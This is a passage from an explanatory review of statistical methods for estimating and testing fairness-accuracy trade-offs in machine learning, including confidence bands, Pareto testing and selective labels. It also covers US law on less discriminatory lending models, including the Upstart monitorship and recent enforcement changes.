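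The comparison covers one dataset and one competing method, and Wilms and Heitz call the imitation an anecdotal observation. They also chose the best threshold pairs using the same test data they plotted, which makes their curve look slightly too good.

### When one model's thresholds fall short

The argument for thresholds assumes that the scores are close to the true probabilities. Woodworth (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that correcting a trained model afterwards can otherwise be far from optimal under equalized odds. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose half of each group repays, group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, and the lender may use only one of two features:

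| Feature | Correct in group 1 | Correct in group 0 | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 50% | 0.86 |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

Each percentage applies equally to repayers and defaulters. The first feature gives the more accurate model, but its predictions are no better than chance in group 0. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender must decide at random in group 1 as well, which lowers accuracy to 0.50. The second feature satisfies equalized odds without correction, at an accuracy of 0.80.

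The failure comes from restricting the model to one feature. A model with both features and group membership would have an accuracy of at least 0.92, and post-processing would lower this only to 0.80, the highest accuracy that the features allow in group 0. Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models, but they accept that it may occur on smaller datasets, where scores are further from the true probabilities. Woodworth also argued that finding a nearly optimal classifier directly is computationally intractable, so the alternative to post-processing is usually another approximation.

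Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, used neural networks throughout, on photographs from CelebA as well as on Adult and COMPAS. They object to treating a post-processing curve as the limit for a given type of network, because several other methods beat such curves in their equalized odds experiments. One of the curves came from randomly flipping decisions, which they prove is worse than combining flips with thresholds if the ROC curves are concave. But other methods also beat a curve that combined flips with thresholds.

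Their own method keeps most of a trained network fixed and retrains its last layer, with a separate constant for each group. If the weights in that layer stay the same, changing the constants is equivalent to setting group thresholds. Retraining the weights too gives the method more freedom, and its results were better than or comparable to those of thresholds alone. These results are evidence against the claim that one fixed set of scores is always enough. Like group thresholds, the method requires group membership, so it doesn't help a lender who can't use that information.

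Chai and colleagues also propose their own frontier as an upper limit. They look for the true positive and true negative rates that give the highest accuracy within a fairness limit. Neither overall accuracy nor accuracy on either group may exceed its level under ordinary training. For equalized odds, the frontier was almost flat, and they conclude that satisfying this criterion need not reduce accuracy.

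The flat curve may only show that the limit is too loose. In the lender's first example, the classifier was right for 80% of group 0 and 85% of group 1. A true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in both groups would give the same accuracies with no equalized odds gap. The method would therefore show no loss of accuracy from closing the gap, but it doesn't check whether any model could achieve those rates in group 0.

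### Estimating the best achievable frontier

A useful limit has to account for how much information the features carry. Wang and colleagues use such a limit to separate aleatoric discrimination, which is inherent in the data, from epistemic discrimination, which comes from how people developed the model. Suppose the best possible classifier has an accuracy of 0.87 with no fairness constraint and 0.84 with a gap of at most 0.05, while the lender's model reaches 0.82 at that gap. Of the five percentage points between 0.87 and 0.82, better model development could recover at most two without widening the gap, and recovering any of the other three would take better data.

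For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, accuracy and the usual fairness gaps depend only on the classifier's true and false positive rates in each group. The best rates are easy to compute once one knows which combinations of rates are possible. When Wang and colleagues did not restrict the rates to possible combinations, they got an accuracy of almost 1 at every level of fairness.

The condition comes from a theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Suppose two gamblers bet on an applicant's group and outcome. One knows the applicant's features, and the other knows only the classifier's decision. Because the decision depends only on the features and perhaps chance, the second gambler can't expect to win more than the first, whatever bets are on offer. Blackwell's theorem implies the converse, that if the second gambler has no advantage under any set of bets, some classifier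 has those rates.

There are infinitely many sets of bets, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. Find the most accurate rates that satisfy the fairness limit and all the conditions found so far.
2. Look for the set of bets under which these rates would give the second gambler the largest advantage.
3. Add that set as a new condition and repeat.

Each new condition can only lower the estimated accuracy, so stopping early leaves the estimated limit too high. Wang and colleagues used 20 rounds with up to six bets in a set. The method can also estimate a group-blind limit if group membership is left out of the features.

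On Adult and COMPAS, two existing fairness methods came close to the estimated limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods can improve little on these standard datasets. They trained the models on the entire dataset and tested them on samples from the same records, which treats the dataset as the whole population. The experiment therefore measures how well the methods perform with unlimited data and leaves out the problems of small samples.

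They then erased feature values at random, with a probability of 10% in one group and between 10% and 70% in the other, and filled the blanks with the most common value. As more values went missing in the second group, both the limit and the results of the fairness method they tested fell. A lender in that position would do better to collect the missing information than to try another fairness method.

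Sharma and colleagues estimate the limit from much less. Their method needs only a probability of the positive outcome and a group label for each person, and uses neither features nor recorded outcomes. It works in two steps on separate parts of the data:

1. Use one part to estimate the group shares, and put them into the threshold formula for a chosen λ.
2. Apply the thresholds to the other part. An approved applicant with a probability of 0.7 adds 0.3 expected mistakes, and a rejected applicant with a probability of 0.2 adds 0.2. The average is the estimated error, and the difference in approval rates is the demographic parity gap.

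The method traces the curve by repeating this for many values of λ, halving the range each time to approach the target gap. For demographic parity, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share.

The guarantees assume two groups and correct probabilities that don't bunch at particular values. They hold for one value of λ fixed in advance, so they don't yet cover a whole curve whose values of λ depend on the data. The estimated threshold is also less precise for small groups because the formula divides by the group's share. With 1,000 people in the first part and λ = 0.01, its standard error is about 0.002 for a group with a 20% share and 0.055 for one with a 2% share.

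Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on CIFAR-10H (images labelled by many people, where the share choosing a label serves as its probability) and on Adult. Their estimated error was lower than that of almost every competing method at the same gap, as a limit should be. Only MIFPO, an earlier method for estimating the limit under demographic parity, usually gave a lower error. They explain that MIFPO computes a different lower bound, which need not be the best achievable trade-off. A model with higher error than MIFPO's curve may have little room to improve.

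### When the probabilities are wrong

Outside artificial data, nobody knows the true probabilities. Sharma and colleagues took theirs for Adult from a logistic regression, and Wang and colleagues train a classifier to predict each combination of group and outcome. Errors in these predictions can move the estimated limit in either direction. The table shows the smallest possible error with no fairness limit:

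| True probability of repaying | Probability the model gives | Estimated smallest error | True smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.3 for half | 0.6 for everyone | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the model is overconfident, so no classifier can reach the estimated limit. In the second, a good classifier could beat the estimated limit. The third model is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the applicants do repay, but it ignores a feature that separates good risks from bad ones. Checking calibration would not reveal this error. Its estimate is a limit only for classifiers that use the same scores.

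An error in the predicted probabilities for only one group also distorts the shape of the frontier. If the probabilities for group 0 are too low, the formula rejects applicants whom the best rule would approve. The demographic parity gap is still right for the formula's rule, because it depends only on the actual approval rates, but the rule's estimated error is wrong. The equal opportunity gap may be wrong too, because Sharma and colleagues calculate true positive rates from the probabilities instead of recorded repayments. They leave a theory of noisy probabilities to later work. Wang and colleagues also list errors in the predicted probabilities as a weakness of their estimate, and Chai and colleagues criticize that estimate for varying too much because of these errors.

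Wilms and Heitz suggest that it would be easier to estimate how the true probabilities are distributed within each of the two groups than to predict each individual well. The frontier's position depends only on these two distributions, but recorded outcomes alone don't determine them. If half of a group repays, every member might have a 0.5 probability of repaying, in which case no classifier could beat a coin toss. Or half might be certain to repay and half certain to default, in which case a perfect classifier would exist. Telling these cases apart takes a good predictor or several observations of similar people.

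An estimated limit is wrong if a trained model beats it on new data by more than sampling error can explain. If every model falls short of the limit, either the models are poor or the probabilities are overconfident, and finding out which requires more accurate predictions.

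## Since 2024: confidence bands and tests for frontiers

Fresh test data and nested cross-validation remove selection bias, but sampling error remains. With 50 repayers in the smaller group and 500 in the larger one, the equal opportunity gap still has a standard error of about 0.059. Several researchers have therefore tried to put error bands around frontiers or to test claims about them. The bands are designed to contain different things, and a reader who confuses them will trust a curve too much.

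### What an error band can cover

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is meant for one quantity and one model fixed in advance. If a lender picks a model, draws a new test sample and calculates an interval for the model's gap, the interval contains the true gap in 95% of such samples.

Coverage drops if the lender uses the same data to choose the model and to calculate the interval. In the earlier example, 100 configurations all have a true gap of 0.10, and each interval extends 0.116 on either side of the measured gap. The interval for the configuration with the smallest measured gap contains 0.10 only about 82% of the time if the measurement errors have a correlation of 0.8, and about 8% of the time if they are independent. With independent errors, that interval misses 0.10 whenever any of the 100 measured gaps is more than 0.116 too small. Each gap has a 0.975 chance of not being that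 far off, so the chance that none of them is that far off is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.08.

New test data restore 95% coverage for each model separately, which is called pointwise coverage. Someone who reads a whole curve needs simultaneous coverage, meaning that all the intervals contain their true values at once. Five frontier models, each with one interval for error and another for the gap, have ten intervals. If the intervals failed independently, all ten would be right in 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of samples. Errors measured on the same people are usually correlated, so the real figure lies between 60% and 95%. The Bonferroni correction allows each interval a failure rate of 0.05/10 = 0.005, which guarantees at least 95% simultaneous coverage whatever the correlation but makes the intervals about 43% wider.

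Even a simultaneous band may miss the population frontier, which is the set of best trade-offs that any model in a stated class could reach. Suppose D's true gap is 0.03 at an error of 0.19, but a configuration that nobody tried would have a gap of 0.01 at the same error. As the test data grow, the interval for D shrinks towards 0.03 and eventually excludes 0.01 in almost every sample. A band for the population frontier therefore has to account for models that nobody trained.

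### Comparing two methods across folds

*Uncertainty Matters* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2024) compares the trade-offs of two learning methods, using probabilities instead of a single verdict on which is better.

They start from each group's confusion matrix, which counts true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Before seeing any data, they treat every way of dividing the group among these four cells as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary person to each cell. In the lender's first example, group 1 had 28 repayers approved, 12 repayers rejected, 3 defaulters approved and 57 defaulters rejected. Adding one to each gives 29, 13, 4 and 58, so the true positive rate averages 29/42, or 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

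They then draw many plausible sets of shares for each group, simulate a new confusion matrix of the same size from each set, and calculate accuracy and the gap from the simulated matrices. The resulting joint distribution of the two measures describes what another evaluation of this size might find, so it is wider than a distribution that reflects only uncertainty about the true rates.

Cross-validation complicates the update because the folds' training sets overlap, so simply adding up the matrices would overstate the evidence. Barrainkua and colleagues divide the summed counts by

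1 + (K − 1)ρ

where K is the number of folds and ρ is the correlation between the results of two folds. With ten folds and the common assumption that ρ = 1/K, the divisor is 1.9, and 1,000 people count as 526. They prefer to estimate ρ separately for each method and group, by comparing the method's stability with that of a support vector machine. On a small dataset this takes ten extra rounds of cross-validation on half of the data.

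To check the result, they ran 10,000 different ten-fold partitions of the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute. One comparison set a linear support vector machine with the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues against a method that constrains fairness during training. Differences of up to 0.01 in accuracy or in the equal opportunity gap counted as ties. "Better" in the table means better on one measure and at least tied on the other:

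| Result | Share of the 10,000 runs | Typical partition, ρ = 0.1 | Typical partition, estimated ρ | Misleading partition, ρ = 0.1 | Misleading partition, estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training better | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Constrained training more accurate but less fair | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Post-processing better | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
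| Post-processing more accurate but less fair | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Tie on both | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Of the partitions that pointed to a different conclusion, the misleading partition is the one whose result was furthest from the average. On that partition, the calculation with the usual ρ slightly favoured post-processing, although post-processing was better in only 2% of the runs. With the estimated ρ, the calculation still favoured constrained training.

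The method can be too cautious. Its 95% region for an ordinary support vector machine contained all 10,000 results. For logistic regression with post-processing, the region contained 90% of the results with ρ = 0.1 and 99% with the estimated ρ. All 10,000 runs partitioned the same 1,000 people, so this check shows only how well the method predicts the result of another partition, which is easier than predicting the result for a new sample of applicants.

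The probabilities apply to two procedures chosen beforehand. They account for a hyperparameter search only if the developer repeats the search inside every training fold. Barrainkua and colleagues also advise against more than three objectives, because almost every method is then undominated.

### Testing configurations in order

A lender with a fixed limit on the gap may not need a whole curve. It needs a few configurations that it can trust to stay within the limit, even though it found them by a long search. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, review a method for this called Pareto testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues proposed in 2023. For the lender it would work like this:

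1. Fix the limits, such as an error of at most 0.20 and a gap of at most 0.10, and an acceptable probability of failure, such as 10%.
2. Split the held-out data into two parts. Use one part to find the undominated configurations and to order them from most to least likely to meet the limits.
3. Go down the list using the other part. For each limit, calculate a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this good from a configuration that only just met the limit. Keep the larger of the two p-values.
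4. Certify the configuration if that p-value is at most 0.10. Stop at the first configuration that fails.

Suppose the second part covers 2,000 people, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.02, and the models from the earlier example get these results:

| Model, in order | Error | Gap | p-value for error | p-value for gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.013 | 0.023 | certified |
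| B | 0.16 | 0.07 | below 0.001 | 0.067 | certified |
| D | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.13 | below 0.001 | fails, and testing stops |

The lender never tests A and E. D may well have a true error below 0.20, but 2,000 people are too few to establish that.

With at least 90% probability, every certified model meets both limits. The lender doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because it can certify an unacceptable model only if the first unacceptable model on the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most 10%, however long the list is. A Bonferroni correction for five models would require a p-value of 0.02 or less, and none of the three would pass.

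The guarantee accounts for sampling error and holds for any search, because the p-values come from data the search never used. A search that overfits produces worse candidates, so fewer pass, but the failure rate stays within the limit. The method assumes that the held-out people are independent draws from the population the lender will serve. In its basic form, it also handles only averages over individual cases. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages, so its p-value has to come from a confidence interval for the gap.

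Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the method with wireless scheduling rather than fairness. A base station had to keep the average delay below 10 milliseconds for one class of traffic and below 12 for another. Over 100 random splits of the data, the two procedures that each tested only one limit exceeded the other in 83% and 87% of runs. Farzaneh and Simeone report that Pareto testing kept both delays under control.

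The certified set may be empty. It also doesn't show how good the best achievable trade-off is, because an untried model could beat F and B even if both meet the limits.

### A band around the best achievable curve

Taufiq and colleagues aim at the population frontier for neural networks. For each accuracy, they want a range that contains the smallest achievable gap.

To get an approximate curve, they use an existing technique called You Only Train Once to train one network that takes the weight λ on the fairness penalty as an extra input. Each training step draws λ at random, so the network learns to minimize the penalized loss for many values of λ. After training, they trace the curve by varying λ. In their experiments, the single network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate networks.

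The range is calculated from held-out data, using a different argument for each end. For the upper end, suppose that at one value of λ the network has an accuracy of at least 0.79 and a gap of at most 0.08, each with 97.5% confidence. Both bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the smallest achievable gap at an accuracy of 0.79 is at most 0.08 with that same confidence. This is true even if the network is badly trained, although the upper end is then higher than necessary.

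The lower end of the band is harder to set, because a better network may exist. Suppose the held-out data show that the network's accuracy is at most 0.83 and its gap is at least 0.04. Call the unknown amount by which its gap exceeds the best possible one its shortfall. The smallest achievable gap at 0.83 is then at least 0.04 minus the shortfall. Taufiq and colleagues estimate the shortfall by training a few extra networks with randomly chosen weights. If any of these networks beats the curve, the researchers lower the band by the largest margin.

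Taufiq and colleagues usually trained two extra networks, which moved the lower end of the confidence band for only 2 of 12 curves. Two networks can reveal a shortfall but can't rule one out. They also prove that the shortfall vanishes as the training data grow, but the proof concerns a model with the smallest possible fairness gap on the training data for a given accuracy, while their own network minimizes a smooth stand-in for that gap.

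Trade-offs inside the band are "permissible". Those above it are suboptimal, because a fairer model of the same accuracy probably exists, and those below it are unlikely to be achievable. On COMPAS, the two curves from the same network, evaluated on different draws of test data, both lay inside the band, so the difference between them was not evidence that one was worse. A curve from a poorly trained network lay above the band.

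Taufiq and colleagues used the band to judge other fairness methods on four datasets and three fairness gaps, holding out 10% of the data. These are the shares of each method's results in the three regions:

| Method | Unlikely | Permissible | Suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Post-processing | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Penalty with a log-sigmoid stand-in | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
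| Exponentiated gradient | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Penalty with a linear stand-in | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Kernel density method | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Separate networks, one for each λ | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Hardly any results fell below the band, which supports its lower end in practice. But the competing methods may share the network's weaknesses, so their failure to beat it is only indirect evidence about the best possible model.

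The width of the band depends on how the researcher calculates the intervals. Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the model and holds for any sample size. With 1,000 held-out people, it gives an accuracy interval of ±0.043. For the equal opportunity gap between groups with 50 and 500 repayers, adding the two groups' Hoeffding intervals gives about ±0.28, which is too wide to help the lender. The usual normal approximation gives ±0.116 for the same gap but is reliable only for larger samples. Taufiq and colleagues also tried the bootstrap and Bernstein's inequality, which, like Hoeffding's, holds for any sample size.

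Their guarantee holds for one value of λ at a time, so the band as drawn is pointwise. The accuracy to which each limit applies also depends on the held-out data. If a reader fixes an accuracy and then looks for a λ whose interval reaches it, they are again using those data to select λ, and 95% coverage is no longer strictly guaranteed. A Bonferroni correction over all the values of λ would solve both problems. For 40 values, it would widen the accuracy interval from ±0.043 to ±0.061. The smallest achievable gap never falls as the required accuracy rises, so limits at 40 points would also bound the curve between them.

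### Group sample sizes and the fitted curve

For linear models, more is known theoretically about how quickly the shortfall disappears and which group's data matter most. Fallah and colleagues consider a developer who wants a particular weighting of two groups' prediction errors and fits a single model to samples from both groups. They compare this model's true errors with those of the model the developer would choose if the population were known. Because these are true errors, noise in a test sample doesn't affect the comparison.

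Their bound holds for every weighting at once. With probability of about 1 − δ, the distance between the fitted model's pair of group errors and the intended pair is never more than a constant times the sum, over the two groups, of

√((d + log(8/δ)) / n) + (d + log(8/δ)) / n

where d is the number of features and n is the group's sample size. With 15 features and δ = 0.05, the sum is 0.48 for two groups of 500 and 0.82 for groups of 900 and 100. The same 1,000 people therefore give a bound 70% higher when the groups are so unequal. Because the bound is simultaneous, the developer may look at the whole curve before choosing a weighting. But its constant depends on unknown properties of the population, so nobody can draw a band from it.

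Fallah and colleagues also ask how a developer should divide a fixed data budget. If the developer already knows how the features vary in each group, for example from application files without repayment records, the ratio of the sample sizes should be about

(w₀ × s₀ × v₀) / (w₁ × s₁ × v₁)

Here w is the weight on a group's error, s is the noise in its outcomes and v is the spread of its features. All else equal, a group with twice the noise should get twice as many observations. In a simulation, the best share for one group was 0.71, close to the 0.73 predicted by the theory.

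If the developer has to use the same sample to learn how the features vary, this adds a second source of error. This error grows with the difference between the two groups' best models and is smallest when the groups' samples are the same size. The more those models differ, the more evenly the developer should sample the two groups, even if one group has a larger weight.

In simulations with 30 people from each group, estimating the model from a sample raised prediction error more for the group whose features varied more, even though the groups were the same size. When the features varied equally but the sample had 50 people from one group and 30 from the other, both groups' errors rose by about the same amount, because the same fitted model makes predictions for both. The fitted models also ended up closer to the middle of the frontier than the chosen weighting implied.

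These results use the difference in squared prediction error as the measure of fairness, so they don't apply directly to gaps in approval rates. The same two sources of error appear in an extension to logistic regression. The simultaneous bound covers the choice of weighting but not a search over learning methods or other hyperparameters.

### Describing the frontier by its tangents

Another approach estimates the population frontier without training a set of candidate models. Liu and Molinari proposed it in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), and Liu, Molinari and Velez extended it in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

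The analysis covers every rule that turns an applicant's recorded features into a probability of approval. Each rule has an error rate in each group and a difference between the groups in some fairness measure, such as the approval rate. Because a rule may approve people at random, the set of achievable results is convex. Its support function, which gives the position of the tangent in every direction, therefore describes it completely. In a two-dimensional plot, the tangents are the lines on which weighted sums of the objectives reach their minimum, and because the set is convex, they touch every part of the frontier.

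The position of a tangent is easy to calculate from good predictions. For given weights, each applicant contributes the smaller of the loss from approval and the loss from rejection. The average of these losses over all applicants gives the tangent's position.

Averages have well-understood sampling errors. Liu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the estimated tangents are jointly normal over all directions, which allows simultaneous confidence sets for the frontier. The predictions may come from any machine learning method whose errors shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. The researchers make each person's predictions with models trained on other people, and add a correction that keeps small prediction errors from biasing the average. The theory also assumes that approval and rejection are nearly tied for only a few applicants.

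They use the same tools to test whether a model in use lies on the frontier. If it does not, some other rule is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in one of these respects. They call such a rule a less discriminatory alternative. All results at least as good as the model's form a box, and the model is on the frontier if a plane can separate this box from the set of achievable results.

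A straightforward version of the test breaks down when the model is on the frontier, because the sampling errors in the model's results and in the estimated tangent cancel, leaving the test statistic with no spread to compare it with. Liu and colleagues restore some spread by counting each person half in one estimate and one and a half times in the other, with a coin flip deciding which. The test then has a known rate of false alarms but is less likely to detect a better rule.

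An incomplete search doesn't affect this test, because it compares the model with every possible rule that uses the recorded features. The test does depend on accurate predictions. A rejection shows that a better rule exists for the population, but a developer with limited data may still fail to learn it. As of October 2026, Liu and colleagues were still developing the software and the applications to real data, so they had reported no numerical results.

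### Outcomes observed only for selected people

The methods so far assume that the data contain everybody's outcome. But a lender observes repayment only for the people it lends to, and a court observes reoffending only for the defendants it releases. Error rates calculated from these records may differ from those of the whole population, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't correct this.

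Liu and colleagues offer two ways to handle the missing outcomes. The first assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to group or outcome, and that everybody had some chance of selection. The researcher can then weight each observed person by one over their probability of selection. If the lender approved 25% of applicants of some type, each approved applicant of that type counts as four. The weighted data identify the frontier, and the confidence sets and test described above apply. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on unrecorded interviews or documents that help predict repayment.

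The other way makes no assumption about why people were selected. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, with error rates measuring accuracy and the demographic parity gap measuring fairness. That gap depends only on decisions, so the missing outcomes affect only the error rates. Liu and colleagues fill in each missing outcome so that the model under review is right. If another rule still does better in this most favourable case, it does better whatever the missing outcomes were.

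Suppose the model would reject all 100 applicants of one type. Loan officers had approved some of them in the past:

| Approved in the past | Repaid | Mistakes from rejecting all, at least | Mistakes from approving all, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 60 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| 40 | 36 | 36 | 4 + 60 = 64 |

In the first case, approving everyone avoids at least 20 mistakes, even if all 30 applicants with unknown outcomes would have defaulted. In the second, 90% of the known borrowers repaid, but too many outcomes are missing to guarantee an improvement.

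A change for one type of applicant also affects the parity gap, so the full method combines such decisions across all types. Liu and colleagues prove that if the model is off the frontier for every possible set of missing outcomes, then a single alternative rule lowers the error in both groups without widening the gap, whatever those outcomes are. They also calculate the largest improvement that any rule can guarantee for both groups. The result requires some observed repayers and some observed defaulters among every type of applicant, so a lender that has never approved a certain type can't use it.

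Liu and colleagues can also outline the region containing every point that could lie on the frontier for some possible values of the missing outcomes. The edge of this region may not itself be a possible frontier, because different points on it may require different outcomes for the same people. The region accounts for the missing outcomes but not yet for sampling error, because the confidence procedure for it was still unfinished in October 2026.

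## Since 2024: how long to search for a less discriminatory model

A statistical test can show that a fairer and equally accurate rule exists, but a lender still has to find one by training and measuring candidate models, and it can always train another. Under US discrimination law, a company may be liable for using a model when a less discriminatory one would have met its needs equally well, so when to stop searching is also a legal question.

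### The less discriminatory alternative in US law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Claims of disparate impact have rested mainly on three federal laws: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for employment, the Fair Housing Act for housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for credit. (A 2026 federal rule denies that the third covers disparate impact.)

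Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe how such a claim proceeds:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact. For a lending model, this usually means a difference in approval rates.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which would serve the same need with less disparity.

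The third step in effect compares two points on a plot of error against the demographic parity gap. Suppose the lender uses model A from the earlier example, with an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.12, and a rejected applicant proposes model B, with an error of 0.16 and a gap of 0.07. The law is unsettled on whether B is good enough. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", which B is not if the phrase is taken literally. The federal housing department declined to adopt that phrase, and examiners' procedures for lending have at times accepted an "approximately equally effective" alternative. Courts have rejected alternatives that would cost a company a lot, but have also held that avoiding some administrative expense is not a defence.

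Courts have also disagreed about who has to look for the alternative. In the early 1970s, several required the company to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the third step, which puts the burden on the plaintiff. In 1989 the Court made the plaintiff's task harder. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision, but did not explain what that law was.

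### A duty to search, and the objection that it has no end

Black and colleagues argue that when the practice is a model, the company should have to show at the second step that it made a reasonable search for alternatives. Many models can have about the same accuracy and still approve different people, so a less discriminatory one very probably exists. The company already trains and compares many models, while a rejected applicant lacks the data and computers to do the same. They think adding a disparity measure to an existing hyperparameter search would be practically trivial.

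They don't say how many models are enough. They argue that what is reasonable depends on the company's resources, the size of the disparity, the state of research and what competitors do, and that the company should document why it stopped. Critics object that such a search could go on forever. A model with 50 possible inputs has more than 10¹⁵ subsets of inputs, and each subset can be trained with different hyperparameters.

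In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) made the objection precise by proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a less discriminatory classifier that is at least as useful. This means no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also proved that an efficient method can get as close as one likes to the smallest possible disparity if the company knows the population's distribution. If the law counted only alternatives that improve on a model by more than some small amount, the computational difficulty would hardly matter.

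Companies have samples instead of distributions, and on a sample some alternative can beat almost any model. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly those people in the lender's old data who repaid, and approves everyone who has applied since. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity among the newer applicants, but it is useless for anyone else. They conclude that a court has to judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants.

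Hindsight causes a similar problem. Two models may score the same on every measure during development and then differ once thousands of new people have applied. A plaintiff with the new data could present the better one as an alternative, even though the lender could not have told them apart when it chose.

### The Upstart dispute

The best-documented search on a real lending model concerns Upstart, a US company whose machine learning model helps banks decide on consumer loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, raised concerns that the model's use of education data disadvantaged graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor.

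Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) summarizes the result. The monitor found no sign that any single input was standing in for race, but Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's, which triggered a search for alternatives. The monitor used an optimization method to try a large number of combinations of the existing inputs, and it tuned the model's hyperparameters. (Black and colleagues describe this as a search through every possible combination, which goes beyond the monitor's own account.)

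The search found an alternative that the monitor considered viable and that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended a standard for judging alternatives to later versions. Upstart objected that the standard would reduce accuracy too much, and the two sides never agreed.

Both measured accuracy by cross-validation, using an error score that reflects the risks of default and early repayment. They made different comparisons:

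- The monitor calculated the standard error of the current model's average score, which was 10 points with five folds. It treated an alternative as good enough if its average score was within 10 points of the current model's.
- Upstart calculated the difference between the two models on each of at least 15 folds, and tested whether the average difference could be due to chance.

Suppose an alternative is 6 points worse on average. Each model's score has a standard deviation of 22 points between folds, but the difference between the models has a standard deviation of only 4, because a fold full of unpredictable borrowers raises both scores. Over 15 folds, the average difference has a standard error of about 1 point, so the alternative is clearly worse by Upstart's test. With five folds, it passes the monitor's test because the margin is 10 points, but with 15 folds the margin would shrink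 to just under 6 points and it would narrowly fail.

Upstart's test is better for finding out whether the alternative is less accurate. The monitor wanted to know whether the loss would matter in practice, and argued that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted its current model. But a standard error is a poor measure of whether a loss matters to a business, because it shrinks as a lender collects more data. With enough data, Upstart's test will also reject an alternative for a trivial loss. The lender could avoid both problems by setting the largest acceptable loss in advance, in business terms, and testing whether the actual loss is likely to exceed it.

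Whether a lender adopts an alternative model depends largely on the standard chosen. The lender has optimized its current model for accuracy, so most alternatives score at least slightly worse, and the monitor warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt one. In this case, the alternative was almost indistinguishable from the current model when judged only on predicting default.

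Measurements of disparity are uncertain too. The monitor required any reduction to be statistically significant and checked this with the bootstrap, which does not remove selection bias. According to the announcement on Upstart's website, the company offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate this.

### How lenders search

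Most lenders search far less widely than the monitor did. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about practice at US lenders. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model, checks the disparity and repeats for each input. With 50 inputs, that gives 50 candidates, all close to the original. A few participants described building thousands of candidates with different designs and choosing the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the required performance.

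One engineer's firm set the length of its search by budget, spending a fixed sum on a fixed number of alternatives. Its lawyers approved because the firm used demographic data only to measure finished models. Many lenders fear that any closer use would count as disparate treatment, so they keep such data away from the people who build models. One lender gave its modellers an automatic estimate of bias, but somebody who ran it 150 times could in effect recover the demographic information. The lender therefore limited the number of runs, and this legal worry directly limits the length of its search.

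Lenders differed just as widely in how much accuracy they would give up. Some would give up none, and one participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another asked why lenders would let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. The sample included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, so it can't show how common each practice is.

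### Enforcement since 2025

Interview participants said that lenders tested their models mainly because federal examiners expected it, and worried less about lawsuits. That pressure has since weakened. Black and colleagues recount that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, announced that it would no longer pursue bias on statistical evidence alone, and that an executive order then suggested that disparate impact liability was unconstitutional. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

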